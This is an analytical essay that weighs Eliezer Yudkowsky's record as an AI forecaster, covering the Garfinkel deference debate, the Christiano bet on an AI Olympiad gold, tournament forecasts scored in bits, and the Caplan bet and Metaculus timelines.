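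In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) still defends a scenario in which a small team takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm much more powerful than today's AI algorithms, and that someone will find it. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would then be enough to train and run a human-level AI.

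Jotto999's essay is relevant here only for its comments. Byrnes links to Christiano's phrase "improbable and crazy" as an example of how researchers now dismiss the scenario. He first wrote that Christiano had elsewhere presented the small-group expectation as a failed prediction. After a reader objected that Christiano had never said it failed, Byrnes changed this to say that Christiano had used it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. The correction matters because AGI hasn't arrived by Yudkowsky's standard, so the prediction is still open.

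Byrnes's scenario looks unlikely. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier, with a few exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. His case also relies on the idea that language models are naturally limited to existing human knowledge, but models have since proved theorems that no person had proved. If they aren't limited in this way, large companies may well reach AGI before anyone finds the algorithm he has in mind.

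### Garfinkel's examples

Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* a month after Jotto999's essay, though he had written most of it before the essay appeared. Deference here means adopting someone's probability because of who they are, without judging the arguments. Garfinkel worried that readers of Yudkowsky's April announcement were coming to believe that doom was nearly certain on Yudkowsky's authority.

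Garfinkel gave two examples of predictions that had clearly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first planned to build a superintelligence in time to prevent the disaster. In 2001 the institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

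Garfinkel considered three other examples more disputable. One was the FOOM debate, in which Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Garfinkel thought this claim needed very strong support, but he found the arguments for it weak, such as those based on the small size of the human genome and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. Another was that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky had put the chance of doom at around 50%, even though his arguments still had important gaps. The last was that he had relied too heavily on theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. A sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

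Habryka strongly disliked the essay. He compared the first two examples to digging up someone's high-school essays, and noted that Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The institute had also called its dates "only a guess". Habryka agreed with Yudkowsky on the disputed examples, and argued that it makes no sense to blame someone for not admitting mistakes they don't think they made.

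The sixth complaint is the weakest. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky mocks his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected nanotechnological war before 2015. As another commenter said, disowning an old prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Disowning it is evidence that he learned something, and Garfinkel reasonably asked whether Yudkowsky had applied the lesson to his present certainty about AI.

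Even a failed prediction with a date range is hard to score if the forecaster gave no probability. Habryka thought 2005 to 2020 sounded like a range Yudkowsky was 70% sure of. If so, his log score for the miss is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74. If he was 90% sure, it is log₂ 0.1, or −3.32, which is nearly twice as bad.

The bigger problem is how the examples were selected. Garfinkel called them "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Suppose a critic searching an unreliable thinker's old writings would find two such failures 90% of the time. If the same search would also find two for 60% of reliable thinkers, finding them multiplies the odds that someone is unreliable by only 1.5. If it would find two for 10% of reliable thinkers, it multiplies those odds by nine.

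Habryka's view is close to the first case, since he was confident he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel's is closer to the second. He thought it very unusual for someone so young to decide that a technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organization and spend years on the problem. This answers the comparison with school essays well, but nobody in the exchange had searched other people's early writings in the same way, so the factor remains a guess.

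Garfinkel later listed what he would change in the essay. He said he had hardly argued for his main conclusion about how much to defer, and should have either defended it or offered the essay simply as some evidence about reliability. He also said he should have explained that the examples were those that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He would have made clearer that his complaint about sudden progress was about overconfidence at the time, and might have dropped the example about rational choice. He still believed the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

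### How much weight an overconfident thinker deserves

Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but considered this conclusion plainly false. He argued that Yudkowsky is one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and that most people with cleaner records never made any big claims. He proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight.

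Ngo gave an example in which an organization's value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's claims, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely to be true and everyone else thinks are 10% likely. Someone who assumes that Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of two cuts his figure to 45%. Giving that figure 30% of the weight and everyone else's 70% yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. The organization then looks twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky, but Ngo thought a factor of two seldom changes a decision about grants when everything else is so uncertain.

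Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the differences were often far larger. Work to prevent extinction by engineered diseases matters in only one world in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half if the figure is below 50%. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Bensinger doubted that it was Yudkowsky's real number. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources among whole worldviews instead of averaging probabilities one at a time. Shah agreed that this was a reasonable method, but noted that reducing one worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 still moves a fifth of the money.

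Ngo argues persuasively that originality deserves credit, and anyone choosing which ideas to investigate should probably give Yudkowsky more attention than Garfinkel's rule suggests. Garfinkel replied that choosing ideas to investigate is a separate matter from deciding whose probabilities to trust, and that it matters a good deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He added that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it's true, and may have been early because of overconfidence.

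Ngo's correction also depends on knowing how overconfident Yudkowsky is, and Ngo only assumed the factor of two. Halving a probability of 99.99% gives about 50%, while dividing its odds by a hundred gives about 99%. Scored forecasts would give some idea of which correction to use.

### The charge of a double standard

Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky used "track record" for verbal successes that had never been scored, but later retweeted Garfinkel's essay, which listed failures that were just as unscored. Bensinger called this inconsistent. He already found the narrow use of the term odd, because it would exclude from Linus Pauling's track record both his achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. He would accept the usage if people applied it consistently, but he said critics had used it to exclude Yudkowsky's successes and not his failures.

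Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's essay didn't supply a forecasting track record either. But he argued that if someone without a track record suggests he has been anticipating events well, it is fair to point out things he said that seem wrong, even if nobody can score them. Jotto999 said he would do the same to any pundit, and that accepting Bensinger's objection would protect every pundit whose claims are too vague to score.

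Failed predictions can refute a claim about someone's forecasting record even if no one has kept a full log of their predictions, but the failures have to be relevant to the claim. Yudkowsky claimed to have done better than Hanson and to have seen early that AGI would matter. Garfinkel's criticism of the FOOM debate bears directly on the first claim, whereas a wrong guess about nanotechnology in 1999 bears on neither.

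The principle also can't support everything Garfinkel wanted from his examples. He used them to estimate how reliable Yudkowsky is in general, and that estimate should also include the unscored successes, including CYC and the early warning about AI. Bensinger was right that anyone who accepts the essay as evidence of a bias has to accept those successes as evidence too. Jotto999 came close to agreeing when he wrote that "this stuff is a spectrum" and that there was some information about Yudkowsky's forecasting outside any formal record.

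They still disagreed about how informative the formal part of that spectrum is. Bensinger guessed that a hundred past predictions about AI benchmarks from each influential effective altruist would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason about AGI. But he would change his mind considerably if somebody forecast AI progress extremely well for several years, because he and Yudkowsky doubted that it was that predictable.

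## Evidence from bets and scored forecasts

Yudkowsky has put a probability on at least one disputed question about AI that now has an answer. The question was whether an AI would, by 2025, win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky and Christiano discovered that they disagreed about this while arguing in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms of their bet in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

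### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, although the Olympiad had fixed dates and a marking scheme. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view of the future than under his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano was willing to put a 25% probability on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before then unless the world ended.

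Yudkowsky first gave at least a 16% chance to an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing set of rules for an AI attempting the International Mathematical Olympiad. When he noticed that the rules required the AI's makers to release it as open source before the contest began, he called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as more than 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano had at first thought 2025 was out of reach. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for an AI solving the year's hardest problem. He invited Yudkowsky to raise his number, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he won, and later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

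Dropping the open-source condition mattered a great deal, because the companies that reached gold in July 2025 had not released their systems. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept the condition and was still open in August 2025, with an estimate of August 2026.

The two men had also left the deadline unclear. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's set a deadline of the end of December. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about the difference. One thought a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another objected that such a model would not have existed before the 2024 contest.

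Christiano told the traders that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone, and he later posted detailed rules. The AI had to fully solve enough problems in the time human contestants get. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He said he would have given about a 10% chance to a looser version in which companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, "we just weren't predicting the same event."

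The deadline did not affect the outcome. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. Both models scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. IMO graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the market resolved to yes.

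*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the result less than clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system did. But that was a separate forecast, and Yudkowsky had given no probability for it. Christiano deserves some credit for giving an AI only a 4% chance of solving that problem, but he still lost the bet on gold.

Luck may also have helped Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates each problem's difficulty. By his ratings, only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy as the five the models solved, and the sixth was among the three hardest in that period. The same models might have missed gold on a more typical set. But easy problems raise the threshold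 for gold, and in 2025 a contestant needed complete solutions to all five. The year before, a specialised Google system had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though with more time than the rules allow. It had solved a harder problem than any of those five.

### What a win was worth

Christiano had worked out the stakes in advance. Yudkowsky gave a gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The stakes were lopsided because both men thought a gold unlikely, and Yudkowsky won because he had given it the higher probability.

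Yudkowsky's one-bit lead comes from comparing his 16% on a looser deadline with Christiano's 8% on a stricter one. Using Christiano's 10% for the looser deadline would shrink the lead to 0.68 bits. But it seems fair to give Yudkowsky the full bit, because Christiano named the 10% only in 2025 and had published the 8% with an invitation to correct the terms.

One bit is still weak evidence. Even if 16% was exactly the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain an average of only 0.05 bits from a bet like this (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). If the odds that his probabilities were the better ones started out even, he would need nearly ninety such bets, on unrelated questions, before his expected gain was enough to raise them to twenty to one. The bet also can't establish calibration, because a single gold medal can't show how often the events to which Yudkowsky gives 16% happen.

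Christiano at first wrote that anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won their bet. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved the remark to a footnote. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while people want to know whose picture of AI is right.

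He expected a gold to change his mind about AI more than about Yudkowsky. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, with smaller changes if the hardest problems remained unsolved. But he thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, a large part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

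### The same question in a tournament

Jotto999 wanted to see Yudkowsky's forecasts next to those of people with proper records, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament makes this possible for one question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and experts on various threats to humanity for the tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their forecasts of an Olympiad gold. In the table below, "surprise" is the log score without its minus sign, so lower is better.

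| Forecaster | Final forecast | Probability of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

Yudkowsky scored 0.9 bits better than the experts and 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters. Christiano, whom he beat, scored about the same as the typical expert.

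The tournament's conditions differed somewhat from the bet's. The tournament asked for the year in which an AI would win gold, and the institute derived the probability for 2025 from those answers. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, after one of the bet's four contests had passed without a gold, which justified a slightly lower probability. But they had also seen that spring's advances, which had made other forecasters more optimistic. According to figures in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast for the first gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022. The superforecasters made a worse forecast than Yudkowsky despite having more information.

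The comparison also favors Yudkowsky because the tournament's participants answered questions somebody else had written, whereas he and Christiano had looked for a question they disagreed on. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which Christiano's first guess was furthest off. A fairer test would include the subjects on which Yudkowsky declined to bet.

Others also did better than Yudkowsky. A commenter under Christiano's post gave 30%, citing little more than a hunch that the problem would be easier than people thought, and so was surprised by only 1.7 bits. The Manifold market stood at 58% soon after it opened, before a trader who considered this absurdly high bet it down to 40%. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. If so, Yudkowsky's number was rather cautious by engineers' standards, though bold by those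 of superforecasters.

### Whether expertise helps

Jotto999 had said that experts have an underwhelming edge in forecasting, without offering data on AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the results support the claim overall. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts did outperform a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant.

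The experts did better on AI. Besides the Olympiad, the tournament asked about three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The experts gave a 21.4% probability to the score that models eventually reached on MATH, a set of contest problems, and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and 43.5% and 20.1% on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The experts finish six bits ahead when the log scores of these group probabilities are added up over all four questions. This lead is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were unrelated, because a person who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them.

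The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. On climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. A tendency to expect rapid progress would make specialists' forecasts more accurate when their field advances quickly, and four AI questions are too few to distinguish it from real insight.

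Some people who worked on AI underestimated it too. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that forecasters on an earlier set of questions had also put too little probability on the scores that models reached on MATH and MMLU, and that its author and the experts he talked to had made the same mistake. In 2021 Alexander Wei predicted that models would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 he announced the gold medal won by the OpenAI team he led.

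Jotto999's premise therefore holds for forecasting in general but looks weaker for AI. It gives little reason to dismiss Yudkowsky's judgement about AI in advance, though he doesn't necessarily share the experts' lead.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, which complicates any comparison of this kind. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and people who expect upheaval tend to do badly on such questions. Yudkowsky expects business as usual until a sudden end, so he could have done well on them whether or not he is right about the end.

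### Whether short-range accuracy helps with the long range

Jotto999 had also argued that good forecasts over three years are some evidence of good judgement over thirty. The institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate participants didn't consistently hold any particular view of long-term risk.

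In the tournament, participants who scored better did not tend to give lower odds of extinction. This can't refute Jotto999's argument, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100, and because the participants were too similar in accuracy to divide into the well-calibrated and badly calibrated groups that his argument compared. But the result does count against how he applied the argument in the comments, where he judged Yudkowsky's odds of extinction far too high because people who scored well on other questions gave lower ones.

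Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. If people who disagree about 2100 mostly agree about the next three years, scoring their forecasts for those three years can't settle their disagreement. Karger and colleagues also warn that even skilled forecasters may have limited ability to foresee unprecedented events.

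Short-range questions may be more useful for judging views about when AI will reach human level than about how dangerous it will be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things could expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to arrive late. But Yudkowsky's mockery in 2022 was about dates, and a few years of scored benchmark forecasts would have given his readers some evidence for judging his timelines.

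### Other bets and the weak-AGI question

LessWrong's public registry of bets includes some that Yudkowsky lost. His best-known open bet is with the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because he could not pay Yudkowsky after the end of the world.

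The bet shows that Yudkowsky was willing to attach his name to the danger of doom by 2030, but very little about how likely he thought it was. If the timing of the payments is ignored, the terms imply a probability of at least 50%, since an even chance of owing $200 balances the $100 in hand. But Yudkowsky received the $100 thirteen years before the debt falls due. Anyone who could invest it at about 5.5% a year above inflation would double it in that time and break even without believing in doom at all. Yudkowsky also gave a half-joking motive, which was to use Caplan's habit of winning bets to help humanity survive.

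Yudkowsky has since posted questions on Manifold, but this falls far short of what Jotto999 requested. A trade there shows that the trader thinks the price is too high or too low, but it may not show the trader's own probability. Yudkowsky has not published a large set of scored AI forecasts on Metaculus or elsewhere.

The Metaculus question behind Yudkowsky's remarks of April and May 2022 was still open in July 2026. The community median for the first weakly general AI was then 3 September 2027, almost the same as in December 2022, when it was October 2027. Yudkowsky was right that the April 2022 median would soon look out of date. But anyone who took him to mean that the median would keep getting earlier would have been wrong about the period from December 2022 to July 2026 as a whole.

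The Metaculus crowd he mocked also expected AI earlier than other forecasters did. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI date forecasts with the institute, notes that the Metaculus median was 2028 on the day the tournament closed. For a system that could pass a similar but harder list of tests, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The harder tests account for some of that gap, but probably not for three decades of it.

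If a system passes the Metaculus tests in September 2027, the median forecast of 2033 from 18 April 2022 will have been about six years too late, and Yudkowsky will have been right to call those forecasters slow. That still won't show how far ahead of them he was, because the only date he had offered was "well before 2050", which fits 2033 and 2027 equally well.
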